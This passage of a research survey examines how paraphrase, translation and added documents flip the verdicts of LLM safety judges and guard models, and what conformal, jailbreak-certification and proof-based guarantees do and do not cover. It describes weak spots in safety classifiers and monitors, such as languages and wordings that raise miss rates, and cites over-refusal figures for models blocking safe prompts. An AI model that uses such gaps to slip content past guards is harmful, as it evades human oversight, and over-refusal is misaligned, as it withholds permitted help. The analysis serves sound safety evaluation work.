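Irrelevant passages also flip labels. With five random Wikipedia passages, Llama Guard 4 flipped its labels on queries more often than it did with relevant passages, while Llama Guard 3 and the gpt-oss models flipped theirs less often. A single passage caused most of the effect.

Only the text around the query changes here, so this isn't strictly paraphrasing. The guard was instructed to classify the user's last message, which now consisted mostly of encyclopedia articles, so its task had arguably changed. The correct label was still "unsafe" because the message still contained the harmful request. A miss rate measured on bare queries is therefore the wrong figure for an application that adds documents before running the guard.

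### Translation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger also translated the user requests into five languages, again leaving the agent's actions unchanged. For every guard whose verdicts changed at all, translation flipped more verdicts than English rewording did. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the flip rate exceeded that of the spacing control by an average of 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili. Claude Sonnet 5, tested only in German, French and Turkish, showed no significant change in either error rate.

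The direction of the errors varied by model. Nemotron Nano 9B missed 46% of unsafe steps in English and 7.4 percentage points more in Amharic. Nemotron 3.5 30B instead blocked 5 percentage points more of the safe steps. Some of ShieldAgent's label changes were improvements, because its false alarm rate fell in all five languages.

The flips are also spread very unevenly across requests. TS-Guard, another guard built for agents, flipped on 9.3% of steps in Turkish, but on the 26 steps from one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, the share it blocked rose from 12% to 92%. With only 58 requests in the test, a few such cases can shift the result, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

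When the content being judged is translated, the loss in performance depends on the language and the guard. The usual measure is F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. On translated prompts in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard 8B in its strict setting scored 89.8 in English and between 85.7 and 87.2 in eight other widely spoken languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports much larger drops for two guards when both the policy and the dialogue are in African languages, from 63.7 in English to 41.8 for Qwen3Guard and from 50.2 to 37.6 for Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard, which was designed for many languages, rose from 58.3 to 60.9. Part of the drop may come from translating the policy, which serves as the guard's instructions. F1, like average accuracy, can't show how many labels changed.

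The models that safety classifiers protect are also inconsistent across languages. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but 69.5% of the same prompts in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other eleven languages.

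English isn't always the safest language, though. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of models and sampling settings in ten languages. Twenty-two of them, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok models, gave unsafe answers most often in English.

Translated text also tests whether the classifier knows the language, so translation isn't strictly a form of paraphrase. A person who can't read Amharic would mislabel Amharic text, but that wouldn't show they were sensitive to wording. Translation can also change the meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in another language, but severe mistranslations accounted for some of the largest gaps. For those prompts, the classifier or model may have responded correctly to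 a request the researchers didn't intend to test.

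## What do existing guarantees assume about wording?

Rewording changes a few percent of verdicts for many judges and classifiers. A useful safety guarantee often has to bound a miss rate of about that size, so it matters whether the proof covers rewording. Nearly all existing guarantees assume that the evaluator's instructions stay fixed, but they differ more in which rewordings of the content being evaluated they cover.

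### A bound from counting misses

Suppose a tester draws 300 unsafe responses at random from some source, and a judge flags every one. If the judge's true miss rate were 1%, it would have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of flagging all 300, and at higher miss rates the chance would be smaller. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With no misses on *n* responses, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

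Content wording affects this bound through the sampling, because the 300 responses contain the source's phrasings in roughly the proportions the source produces them. The bound doesn't cover a phrasing that is rare in this source and common in another. The responses must also be independent draws. If the tester had written 30 responses in ten phrasings each to make up the 300, and the judge always treated the ten alike, the test would be equivalent to one with only 30 responses, and the limit would be 9.5%.

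Every response is judged under the same wording of the instruction, so testing more responses doesn't show how the judge would behave under a different wording. A run of 30,000 responses with no misses would lower the limit on the miss rate to 0.01%, but only for that judge with that instruction. Weng and colleagues found that switching to an equivalent policy changed about 4% to 8% of verdicts, beyond the variation between repeated runs, for three of their five judges. If a rewording made a judge pass 4% of the unsafe responses, its miss rate would be four times the 1% limit. That limit would still be correct, because it applies only to the judge with the original wording.

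### Conformal calibration

When a judge returns a score, somebody has to choose a threshold. *Conformal calibration* is a way of choosing it that comes with a bound, whatever the distribution of the scores. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies it to a gate that blocks or allows an agent's tool calls before they take effect. A judge gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks any call that scores at or above the threshold. To set the threshold, the developer

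1. collects *n* labelled violations and has the judge score them,
2. picks a tolerable miss rate *δ* and computes *k*, which is (*n* + 1)*δ* rounded down,
3. puts the threshold at the *k*-th lowest of the *n* scores.

With 99 violations and a *δ* of 5%, *k* is 5, so a new violation gets through only if it scores below the fifth lowest. The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. The new violation is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are ranked, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the bottom five and getting through.

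The bound is an average over possible calibration sets. About one in twenty calibration sets of 99 violations gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 9%. The bound can also hold when the gate is useless. With fewer than 19 violations and a *δ* of 5%, *k* is 0 and the rule blocks everything. This happened with all 23 judges in Ray's main test, where each calibration set held about half of 35 violations. At a *δ* of 10%, the gate with Gemma 2 9B as its judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless items.

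Changing the judge's prompt after calibration breaks the assumption, because the new scores come from a different procedure than the 99 old ones. As with a monitor's threshold, a rewording can shift every score and leave the ranking unchanged. If violations score evenly between 40 and 100 and the new prompt lowers every score by 6 points, a threshold set to miss 5% of violations now misses 15%. Another rewording might raise the scores and lower the miss rate. In either case the bound no longer applies, because the proof doesn't cover the new scores.

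If a reworded prompt leaves the policy's meaning unchanged, the existing labels still apply, and the developer can restore the guarantee just by scoring the same 99 violations with the new prompt and recomputing the threshold. This doesn't work if the developer tries several prompts on those violations and keeps the one that looks best, because the choice then depends on the calibration data and not on the new case. In that case, the developer needs fresh violations to set the threshold.

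Exchangeability also requires new violations to resemble the calibration violations in both phrasing and kind. A gate can break this condition when it blocks a call, because the agent may then try something else, or the same thing in different words. In 389 paired runs of an agent under attack, Ray found 34 attacks that succeeded only without a gate and 5 that succeeded only with one.

Ray's theory does have a term for changes in what the judge reads. For an episode of *H* actions, the developer picks a tolerable chance *r* that at least one violation gets through, and sets *δ* to *r*/*H*. If no permitted change can raise the miss rate on a single action by more than *η*, then the chance of an unsafe episode is at most

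$$r + H\eta.$$

Ray's formula is meant for attacks, but it would also cover paraphrases if someone could prove a value of *η* for them. With 20 actions, an *η* of only 3 points raises the bound by 60 points. Testing can only establish a minimum for *η*, since an untried rewording might do worse.

Conformal methods are spreading to other safety tools. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks that develop over several turns, builds its guarantee on an existing classifier such as Llama Guard 3. Anyone who changes the classifier or its template would have to recalibrate.

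### Ranking a prompt against its own paraphrases

Punjabi includes paraphrases in the guarantee itself. The audit that found false alarm rates of 5% to 92% used 150 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that look dangerous, so ordinary users would not see a 92% rate. But 92% is far from any stated error rate, and none of the five classifiers came with a threshold that guaranteed an error rate.

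Punjabi's remedy, *paraphrase-conformal calibration*, treats detection as a statistical test of the hypothesis that a prompt is harmless. It assumes that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, so the original is no more likely than any paraphrase to get the highest score. The method sets a separate threshold for each prompt and uses ranks among paraphrases, which implies that it compares each prompt with its own paraphrases.

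The consequences are easiest to see with a formula for the rank. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), which tests whether a service is really running the model it advertises, uses a standard version that breaks ties at random. Turned round so that high scores count as suspicious, it is

$$p = \frac{\#\{j : s_j > s\} + V\,(\#\{j : s_j = s\} + 1)}{m+1},$$

where *s* is the prompt's score, $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the scores of its *m* paraphrases, and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. The test flags the prompt if *p* is at or below a chosen level, say 10%. If the prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, this happens exactly 10% of the time.

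A perfect classifier might give a dangerous request and all nine of its paraphrases a score of 0.98, far above an ordinary threshold of 0.5. In the rank test, though, all ten are tied, so *p* equals *V* and the test flags the request 10% of the time, just as it would flag a harmless one. If ties count against flagging, *p* is 1 and the test never flags anything. The test detects prompts that score higher than their own paraphrases, so a perfectly invariant classifier can't detect danger this way, except by chance.

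This accounts for most of the drop in detection. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the five classifiers detected 36% to 100% of requests at their default thresholds. After calibration, four of them detected 10% to 14%, close to what Punjabi calls the structural floor, and Llama Guard 4 detected 42%.

Punjabi also proposes the method as a diagnostic to separate classifiers that have learned paraphrase invariance from those that haven't. By the argument above, the classifiers near the floor would be the invariant ones, and Llama Guard 4's higher figure would mean that it reacts to the benchmark's particular phrasings. Both inferences are shaky. A classifier whose scores vary randomly across paraphrases would also be at the floor, because the original is then no more likely than any paraphrase to score highest. And if the paraphrasing model softened some of the harmful requests,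 a good classifier should score the originals higher.

Another difficulty is that the theorem, though exact, requires exchangeability, which seems to fail on the harmless prompts used to test it. False alarm rates fell to between 11% and 23%, in the best case by a factor of 7.7. But if the intended level was 10%, as the floor suggests, 23% is too high for exchangeability to hold. The ranks of the harmless prompts were also far from uniform for every classifier. One plausible reason is that the prompts in these collections were chosen for their alarming words. "How do I kill a Python process?" may well score higher than its paraphrase "How do I stop a Python program?", in which case the two are not exchangeable.

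Punjabi also offers a split-conformal variant. Such methods usually set one threshold using a separate calibration set of harmless prompts. An invariant classifier can do well here because dangerous requests only have to score higher than harmless ones. This approach relies on the usual conformal assumption that new harmless prompts resemble the calibration set.

### Certificates for added or altered characters

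Some certificates from jailbreak research hold for every token or character edit of a specified kind, so they need no assumption about how often each edit occurs.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure called *erase-and-check*, which protects against an attacker who appends up to *d* tokens to a harmful prompt. The procedure erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

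The guarantee holds because, if the attacker added no more than *d* tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original prompt. The procedure therefore flags the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. Variants of the procedure that handle tokens inserted elsewhere work the same way but need many more checks.

The guarantee depends on whether the filter catches the unaltered harmful prompt, so the certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on those prompts, which was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small trained classifier, DistilBERT. Kumar and colleagues estimated the 92% from 60,000 draws, enough to put the error below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. This averages out the randomness in Llama 2's answers, but only under a single system prompt. Their program also counts a prompt as flagged unless the reply contains a phrase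 such as "Not harmful", so an evasive or garbled reply would raise the certified rate. The certificate does not cover false alarms, but in tests with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly.

This guarantee covers a few paraphrases. Erasing the last few tokens of "How do I pick a lock? Thanks in advance." leaves the original question. The guarantee doesn't cover "What's the way to open a door without its key?", because no amount of erasing turns it into the original question, so the filter has to recognise that wording unaided.

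*SmoothLLM*, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses amount to a jailbreak. The idea is that a few typos will break attack strings found by automated search. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that the attack string is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack always fails once *k* or more of the string's characters have changed.

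Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption and found that it rarely holds. Attack success falls off exponentially as more characters change, but it doesn't reach zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3% however many characters change. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, *(k, ε)-unstable*, under which the attack may still succeed with a probability of up to *ε* after *k* or more changes. In their worked case, *ε* is 5% and the fitted curve gives a *k* of 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 at random. A single copy then defeats the attack with a probability of at least about 93%, and a majority of ten copies almost always does.

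The jump from 93% to near certainty depends on *ε* being right for each attack string separately. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success rates over many strings, and an average can hide differences between strings, just as average accuracy hid flips. If 5% of the strings survived every change and the rest never survived, the average would still be 5%, but voting would not stop the survivors, so the guarantee would be about 95% over all attacks.

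The certificate also depends on a judge, a yes-or-no classifier that labels each response as a jailbreak or not. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out that almost every published attack success rate comes from an automated judge of this sort. If the judge misses 40% of successful jailbreaks, a measured *ε* of 3% is really 5%, and rewording the judge's prompt could change *ε* for the same responses.

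This certificate does not cover ordinary paraphrase. A dangerous request in plain, fluent English contains no fragile string to break. Kumarappan and Mehrotra leave changes in meaning and phrasing to future work.

### A bound for every prompt, one answer at a time

One kind of certificate holds for every possible wording of the prompt. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) aims to guarantee that a chatbot stays on its subject, such as health. The method adds a small *guide model* that is trained only on text from that subject and never sees the user's prompt. The main model proposes an answer, and if it assigns that answer a far higher probability than the guide model does, the system rejects the answer and tries again, up to *T* times, before it declines to reply.

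Let *G*(*y*) be the guide's probability for an answer *y* of *N* tokens, and let *k* set how large a ratio the system accepts. Then for every prompt *x*, the probability that the system gives the answer *y* is at most

$$2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

An accepted answer is at most $2^{kN}$ times as likely under the main model as under the guide, and there are at most *T* attempts. The prompt *x* doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so rewording it cannot change the bound. The method also uses no judge, so there is no judge instruction that could be reworded.

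The difficulty is now in the wording of the answer, because the bound applies to one exact string and each paraphrase of a forbidden answer has its own bound. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ per answer for a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate a given off-topic reply once a year. An answer with 30 places where either of two words would do has about a billion wordings. If each had a bound of 10⁻⁹, the bounds would add up to more than 1, so they would not limit the probability that the system gives that answer in *some* wording. The real probability is probably much lower, but proving it would mean adding up bounds over a set too large to list. Emde and colleagues instead check the bound on a finite collection of off-topic texts.

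### Proofs about the last layer of a guardrail

Small character edits are a poor approximation of small changes in meaning, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) does not use them. A classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and the last layer turns that list into a score. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a proof that covered a whole region of representations might cover many paraphrases at once.

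Kezins and colleagues took 10,000 toxic texts, computed their representations in three classifiers they had trained themselves, and drew boxes around them. Each classifier's last layer multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds up the results and applies an increasing function. The lowest score in a box is therefore at the corner where every number takes the value that lowers the score most, so the proof only requires checking that corner. If it scores above the threshold, the classifier flags every representation in the box.

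No box passed for any classifier or threshold. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it sounds, because the worst corner combines the least favourable value of every number. With 100 independent numbers that each contribute between −1 and 1, the sum at the worst corner is −100, while typical sums are within about 12 of zero. Real text may never come near that corner, and Kezins and colleagues can't turn such a point back into words to check whether any prompt corresponds to it.

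They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the representations and computed the share of probability above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, this share was 90% for the classifier built on GPT-2, 80% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for the one built on BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, so how well they describe new toxic text depends on how well the distributions fit.

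A guarantee that covers wording still needs a proof that the paraphrases of a toxic text stay inside the region. The evidence is discouraging for the boxes. A single box around the Llama representations contained only 23% of toxic texts held back from its construction, and using several smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. Even a box that passed would have left most new toxic text uncovered. One of the fitted distributions covered 97%.

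A certificate of this kind also depends on everything before the last layer staying the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted safety classifiers' input representations by about one degree. The classifiers' ability to rank unsafe text above safe text fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. An update to the underlying model could cause a similar shift, so it would void the certificate, just as a new prompt voids a conformal bound.

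### What a proof inherits from its judge

Some rules can be enforced without a judge. Ray gives the example of an assistant that may not transfer more than a set amount to any recipient in a day. A program can enforce this exactly by tracking each recipient's daily total and blocking any transfer that would push it over the limit. The program reads only the amount and the recipient, so the wording of the agent's request doesn't affect the result.

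Another of Ray's rules forbids emailing personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, so a judge has to decide. Ray's theorem on exact enforcement still applies, but it guarantees only that the gate never sends an email the judge has marked as a violation. If the judge misses a violation, the gate sends the email, and this doesn't contradict the theorem.

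The share of violations a judge misses depends on the judge and on what it reads. Ray ran Llama Guard 3 on two sets. It missed 15% of the violations in a hand-made set of 60 agent actions and 46% in a set of attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The false alarm rates were nearly the same (9% and 10%). The second set has only 35 violations, so the interval for the 46% runs from about 30% to 62%. Even so, a bound of, say, 20% established on the first set would clearly fail on the second.

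The two sets differ in the kind of violation as well as phrasing. Ray's explanation is that a classifier trained on categories of harmful content carries over only partly to violations of an agent's policy. Rewording is a milder change, but it could also change the judge's error rate, and the proof would not reveal this because it takes that rate as given. All of Ray's scoring judges used the same prompt, which asks for a whole number from 0 to 100.

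### Certificates that list paraphrase among their conditions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes the assumptions behind its guarantees explicit. Its certificates are files that Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, can verify. Lean can also list every assumption a proof uses. Most of these are standard mathematics or cryptography, but five are judgements about language or data that cannot be proved. One of the five, ParaphraseOracle, is the assumption that the rewordings on a declared list preserve the meaning of the original.

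The theorem that uses it concerns search, where a retrieval system turns a query into a vector of length 1 and looks for documents whose vectors are similar. Let *R* be the largest distance between the query's vector and that of any listed paraphrase. Switching to one of those paraphrases then changes the query's similarity to any document by at most *R*, so a document that clears the system's threshold by more than *R* also clears it under every listed wording.

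For a single document this adds little, because anyone with the list could compute each similarity directly. But one number covers every document, including any added later, though only for the paraphrases on the list. Koomullil also sketches a version for yes-or-no classifiers, which would run the classifier on all the listed paraphrases and release the result only if enough of the outputs agree.

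In a test on 209 short questions, Koomullil had GPT-5 write 25 paraphrases of each and 15 edits that changed the meaning. A good embedding model should move a question's vector further for a change of meaning than for a paraphrase. The strictest comparison requires every change of meaning to move the vector further than every paraphrase. An embedding model from OpenAI met this standard for 30% of the questions, and an open one met it for 20%. For long paragraphs, the standard was met in 98% to 100% of cases. Adding "not" to a short question changes one word, while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them.

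The bound on similarity stays valid in all these cases, but on short questions *R* was too large to be very useful. The ten best-matching documents changed for more than 80% of the question-paraphrase pairs, and the certificate was a poor predictor of which pairs were affected. The assumption about meaning also depends on the judgment of three language models that checked the rewordings. They agreed closely with one another, but they could still share a mistake.

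Stating the assumption gives an auditor something to check, though it doesn't make the assumption true. Koomullil's procedure calls for evidence on the paraphrases every quarter and whenever the paraphrasing model changes. The plain bound of 1% from 300 responses depends just as much on its wording, but the certificate doesn't state that dependence.

### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | What is proved | Inputs covered | What is held fixed |
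|---|---|---|---|
| No misses on 300 unsafe items | Miss rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence | New items from the same source | Judge and instruction |
| Conformal calibration (Ray) | Average miss rate at most *δ* | Violations exchangeable with the calibration set | Judge, prompt and threshold |
| Paraphrase-conformal calibration (Punjabi) | False alarm rate at most a chosen level | Harmless prompts exchangeable with their paraphrases | Classifier and method of paraphrasing |
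| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | If the filter flags a prompt, the procedure flags its altered versions | The prompt with up to *d* tokens added | The original words, the filter and its prompt |
| SmoothLLM (Kumarappan and Mehrotra) | Minimum chance that the vote defeats the attack | Prompts with a (*k*, *ε*)-unstable attack string | The request, the model and the jailbreak judge |
| Domain certification (Emde and colleagues) | Maximum probability of one exact answer | Every prompt | The wording of the answer and both models |
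| Last-layer verification (Kezins and colleagues) | Whether every point in a region scores above the threshold | A region of representations, with no proven link to a set of texts | The whole classifier |
| Exact rules (Ray) | No action that breaks the rule takes effect | Every sequence of actions | The rule and the accuracy of the facts it reads |
| Proof-carrying certificates (Koomullil) | Similarity changes by at most *R* | A finite list of paraphrases | The embedding model and the assumption that the list preserves meaning |

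## What invariance makes a certificate a property of the model?

A bound on a judge's failure rate describes the model, and not just one way of prompting it, if the bound still holds under rewordings that leave the correct verdicts unchanged. The judge's verdicts must also change when the meaning changes, because otherwise a judge that ignored its instructions would qualify. How many rewordings the bound must hold for depends on how people will use it.

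### Four claims about one failure rate

Let *r*(*w*) be a judge's failure rate under wording *w*. In the examples below, *w* is the wording of the instruction and *r* is the miss rate, but the definitions also work for content wording and for other errors. A developer who announces a miss rate of at most 1% could mean any of four things:

1. The *single-wording claim*: *r* is at most 1% for the one wording that the developer tested, $w_0$.
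2. The *average claim*: *r* is at most 1% on average over a declared distribution of wordings.
3. The *share claim*: *r* is at most 1% for at least a stated share of those wordings, say 90%.
4. The *worst-case claim*: *r* is at most 1% for every wording in a declared set.

Each invented judge below has ten equally likely wordings, and its developer tested only one of them.

| Judge | Tested wording | The other nine wordings | Average | Share at or below 1% | Worst |
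|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% each | 4.6% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 1% | eight at 0.5%, one at 5% | 1.0% | 90% | 5% |
| C | 1% | eight at 1%, one at 41% | 5.0% | 90% | 41% |
| D | 1% | five at 0.2%, four at 1.9% | 0.96% | 60% | 1.9% |

The single-wording claim is true of all four judges. The other three claims are false of Judge A, so the single-wording claim implies none of them. The worst-case claim implies all the others, provided the declared set includes the tested wording and everything in the distribution.

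The average and share claims are harder to rank, because judge C meets only the share claim and judge D meets only the average claim. An average slightly limits how many wordings can be bad. If the average miss rate is 1%, at most a tenth of the wordings can have a miss rate of 10% or more.

An average claim suits a figure that pools verdicts from many teams, each with its own prompt. It's less useful to a company that will write one prompt and keep it. If that company happened to pick one of judge D's four bad wordings, it would miss 1.9% of unsafe items every day, so it needs the share claim or a test of its own prompt.

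For changes in how the content is worded, a random sample of real traffic supports a claim about the model's average behavior, but only a claim about its worst-case behavior helps against an attacker who can try many phrasings.

### Carrying a bound from one wording to another

Suppose a developer has certified a judge under $w_0$ and wants to know what the certificate implies about another wording, *w*. Any unsafe item that the judge misses under *w* is either an item it already missed under $w_0$, or an item it caught under $w_0$, in which case its verdict has changed. Let $d(w_0, w)$ be the share of unsafe items whose verdict differs between the two wordings. Then

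$$r(w) \le r(w_0) + d(w_0, w).$$

If the certified miss rate is 1% and rewording the prompt changes the verdict on 6% of unsafe items, the miss rate under the new wording is at most 7%.

The miss rate under the new wording is also at least 5%. Only 1% of the items were misses originally, so at least 5 of the 6 points of flips must be catches that turned into misses. The 1% certificate is therefore false for the new wording, not just unproven. When the certified rate is very low, nearly every flip on an unsafe item is a new miss.

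The bound requires the flip rate on unsafe items because a miss rate is a share of unsafe items. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 responses, 200 of them unsafe, and a rewording changes 50 verdicts, a flip rate of 0.5%. If all 50 changes fall on the unsafe responses, they affect 25% of that group, and the miss rate could rise from 1% to 26%. Most of the low flip rates for safety classifiers come from harmless text, so they can't be used in the bound.

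To bound false alarms, the tester needs the flip rate on safe items. To bound all errors together, the tester can use any representative items, without labels. A developer could run the old and new prompts on a week of traffic and count the disagreements. If the tester has a labelled set of unsafe items, it's simpler to count the misses under the new wording directly. The formula is therefore most useful to someone who has a limit on *d* for many wordings at once, for example from a proof.

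The excess flip rate doesn't work as *d* in this formula. Suppose a judge that samples its answers passes each unsafe item with probability 10% under one wording and 20% under the other. Its miss rate rises by 10 points, but its excess flip rate is only 1 point, because the excess depends on the square of the change. The raw flip rate, 26%, gives a valid but loose bound. The tightest choice for *d* is the change in the probability of each verdict, averaged over the items, which is 10 points here.

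### Why verdicts must also follow the meaning

A judge that labels everything unsafe never misses unsafe content, so it satisfies even the worst-case claim. A bound on false alarms rules out this judge, but it doesn't rule out a judge that ignores the policy and applies its own standard of harm, if that standard happens to match the policy.

A small edit that changes the rule exposes such a judge. For example, a policy might forbid sharing a file "unless the customer has consented and a manager has approved". Changing "and" to "or" allows sharing with the customer's consent alone. This edit changes less of the text than most paraphrases do, but it reverses the correct verdict on some records.

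A certificate can include such edits by bounding both kinds of error under two or more policies that disagree about some of the test items. If two policies disagree about 20% of the items, a judge that ignores the policy text must be wrong about at least 10% of all items under at least one of them.

The idea dates back in psychology to at least 1959, when Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that a measure needs two kinds of evidence. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, and measures of different traits should not agree just because they use the same method. A paraphrase test shows whether results agree across wordings of one policy, and testing with the edited policy shows whether the judge can tell two policies apart.

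### What counts as the same meaning?

All of this assumes that somebody can say which wordings are equivalent. There are at least three reasonable standards, and they give different answers.

By one standard, two wordings are equivalent if every item has the same correct verdict under both. The transfer formula requires exactly this, because it assumes that an unsafe item stays unsafe when the wording changes. But two wordings can meet this standard without being paraphrases. For example, a policy that lists its prohibitions in full can have the same correct verdicts as one that only cites the relevant articles of a statute. A judge that fails on the second may do so only because it lacks information about the statute. The standard is also hard to check, because two policies that differ only on biological weapons have the same correct verdicts on a test set with no items about them.

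Another standard is that readers would understand the two wordings as the same task. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) recommends having two experts confirm this before data collection. Kishore also suggests settling the rubric first, then varying only features such as the order of the descriptions or the role given to the model. On this view, a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different rating instrument.

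Variants of a question can differ in difficulty, though, and readers can overlook this. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, contains 50 variants of each of 100 questions, with the names and numbers changed. Its creators reported that models did consistently worse on the variants and took this as evidence against genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, allowing for differences in difficulty between questions. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. So some of the apparent sensitivity to irrelevant changes was a response to harder arithmetic.

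A stricter standard for policies requires both wordings to impose the same obligations with the same exceptions. Annotators for Weng and colleagues checked roughly this, on six dimensions. The standard makes disagreements specific, so a critic can point out that "verified authorization" became "confirmed consent" and the developer can fix it. But it doesn't apply to content, since a user's request contains no obligations to preserve, and it helps little with a one-line question about whether a summary is coherent.

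For a safety policy, it is probably best to build the set of wordings by comparing obligations and exceptions, then have people check the results for anything the comparison missed. For content, the correct label and some evidence that real users would write that way matter most.

Whatever the standard, the developer should publish the wordings. Kishore notes that paraphrases inflate the measured error if they alter the rubric and conceal errors if they are nearly identical. A developer who wants a good result therefore has a reason to choose nearly identical ones.

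### A certificate that declares its equivalences

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) makes the choice of equivalence part of the certificate. The framework is for coding agents that interpret a request, write a program, test it and decide whether to commit it. Priami asks when one prompt can replace another without changing the final outcome.

The certificate declares, for each stage, which differences count. It also gives an upper limit on each stage's *defect*, which is the most that the stage's output can differ between two inputs that count as equivalent. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the difference between the two prompts' initial interpretations and $\eta_i$ is the limit for stage *i*, then the probability of any declared outcome changes by at most

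$$\varepsilon_0 + \eta_1 + \dots + \eta_n.$$

If the initial difference is 1 point and each of three stages adds at most 2 points, the chance of committing a program can change by at most 7 points. For a single judge, this bound reduces to the transfer formula, where *d* is the change in probabilities.

Priami illustrates the framework with prompts for sorting a list. "Return a sorted copy and leave the input unchanged" is equivalent to a more formal request that also forbids changing the input. A third prompt is nearly equivalent, but there is a 5% chance that the system interprets it as permission to rearrange the original list. Only a check that inspects the original list as well as the returned one can distinguish a program that copies the list from one that overwrites it. A certificate based on the returned list alone would be valid only for people who don't care what happens to the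 original.

The framework separates consistency from correctness. A checker that accepts every program treats all equivalent programs alike but is useless as a safeguard, so the certificate has a separate entry for evidence that the checker accepts only correct programs. Priami also calls for near-miss prompts in any test with a real model, and says a measure that can't distinguish them from paraphrases is inadequate.

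This is still a proof of concept, since Priami set the probabilities in the sorting example by hand and didn't test a language model. Measuring the defects of a real model would be difficult, because a defect is a maximum over all equivalent inputs and sampling only covers the pairs that somebody tries. By Priami's formula, comparing ten pairs of prompts on a yes/no outcome to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 5,900 runs of each prompt, and an eleventh pair could still be worse. The result is a worst-case claim only if the declared set is small enough to test in full.

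### What psychology learned about samples of language

In 1973 Herbert Clark gave the name *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* to a common mistake in psychology, which is to assume that a result found with the particular words in an experiment also holds for other words. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment behind it. Two experimenters want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better, when in fact there is no difference. Each picks a few nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. One finds a significant advantage for nouns and the other for verbs, because each happened to pick some easy words. Testing more people on the same words would only make both experimenters more confident.

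Certifying a judge on thousands of responses but only one instruction has the same problem, because the developer could have written many other instructions.

Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 words. It was right on 61.2% of 500 lists, with a conventional margin of error of about 4 points either way. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy was 88.6%. The margin was correct for new lists under the same wording, but far too small for a claim about whether GPT-4 can count.

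*Generalizability theory* is the standard remedy in educational testing. The researcher declares a universe of acceptable conditions, such as all wordings that express the same rubric, samples several, and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Kishore works through simulated data in which three models rate 120 written requests under four wordings, five times each. Three parts of the variance affect how the requests rank:

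- 1.089 from differences between requests that hold across all prompts and models,
- 0.278 from prompts and models that rank the requests differently,
- 0.108 from differences between repeated runs.

Somebody who only reruns one prompt on one model can't detect the 0.278, because it is the same on every run. It therefore looks like a real difference between requests, and the reliability comes out as

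$$\frac{1.089 + 0.278}{1.475} = 0.93.$$

If a claim covers the whole universe of prompts and models, the 0.278 counts as error, and the reliability of the same ratings drops to 1.089/1.475, or 0.74. Kishore chose the variances for illustration, so the size of the drop is not evidence about real judges.

The theory is about average variance, so it supports something like the average claim but can't rule out one terrible wording. Its conclusions also depend on how the researcher chose the conditions. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three prompting styles as samples from a broader universe of common strategies. The three look more like a deliberate selection than a random draw, so a margin of error that assumes random sampling could be too large or too small.

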